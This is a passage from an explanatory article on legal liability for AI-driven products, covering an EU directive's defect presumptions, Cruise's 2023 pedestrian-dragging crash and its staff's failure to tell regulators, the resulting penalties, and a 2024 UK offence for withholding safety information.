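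Proving a defect in a neural network could still be hopeless for someone without access to it. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume that a product was defective if they refuse. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect was likely. Industry groups feared that these presumptions would make companies pay for harm they hadn't caused, but the maker can rebut them and has the logs. Unless a country decides otherwise, the maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could become the most disputed part of the law, because the makers of a machine-learning system can often claim that a particular failure was undiscoverable.

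The directive doesn't include a test for judging a car that is safer on average than human drivers but kills someone in a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. A court could compare the car with a human driver, with a rival's car or with the same car after a simple repair. Comparing it with the repaired car gives the company the best incentive, because the company would have to fix a known fault even if the car's overall record was excellent.

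### What Cruise left out

All these systems depend on information that companies give regulators, and Cruise lost its permits in 2023 partly because it left some out. That August, California had let the company charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On the night of 2 October, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries, and the driver of the Nissan fled.

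A careful human driver might also have hit the woman, since she landed directly in front of the car, but few people would then have driven on without finding out where she was. Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes, but the car was wrong to do it without checking first. Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix this.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with the authorities. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met the DMV the next morning. At that meeting and others, staff tried to show a video of the whole event, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and didn't mention the dragging aloud. The firm concluded that they had meant the video to show what happened without their having to explain it. It found no evidence that they had set out to deceive the regulators,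 but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise also gave journalists an account that stressed the Nissan driver's part and left out the dragging.

The DMV said it had seen the car stop after the first impact but not what followed, which it learned about from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless trips nationwide two days later, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

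The second reason did more lasting damage than the first. Regulators could test a software repair, but they relied on Cruise for crash reports, mileage and explanations of what its cars had detected. They now had reason to doubt all of these.

Cruise later paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to NHTSA. These penalties total about $2.1 million, a trivial amount compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Losing the permits mattered far more because it stopped the service immediately. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only cause.

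Britain's 2024 Act makes this kind of silence a crime. A company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it had to provide, and the penalties are heavier if what it concealed leads to a death or serious injury. Senior managers who knowingly go along with it can be prosecuted too. The offence applies even if no one can explain why the software made its mistake, because it depends on what people knew and chose not to report.
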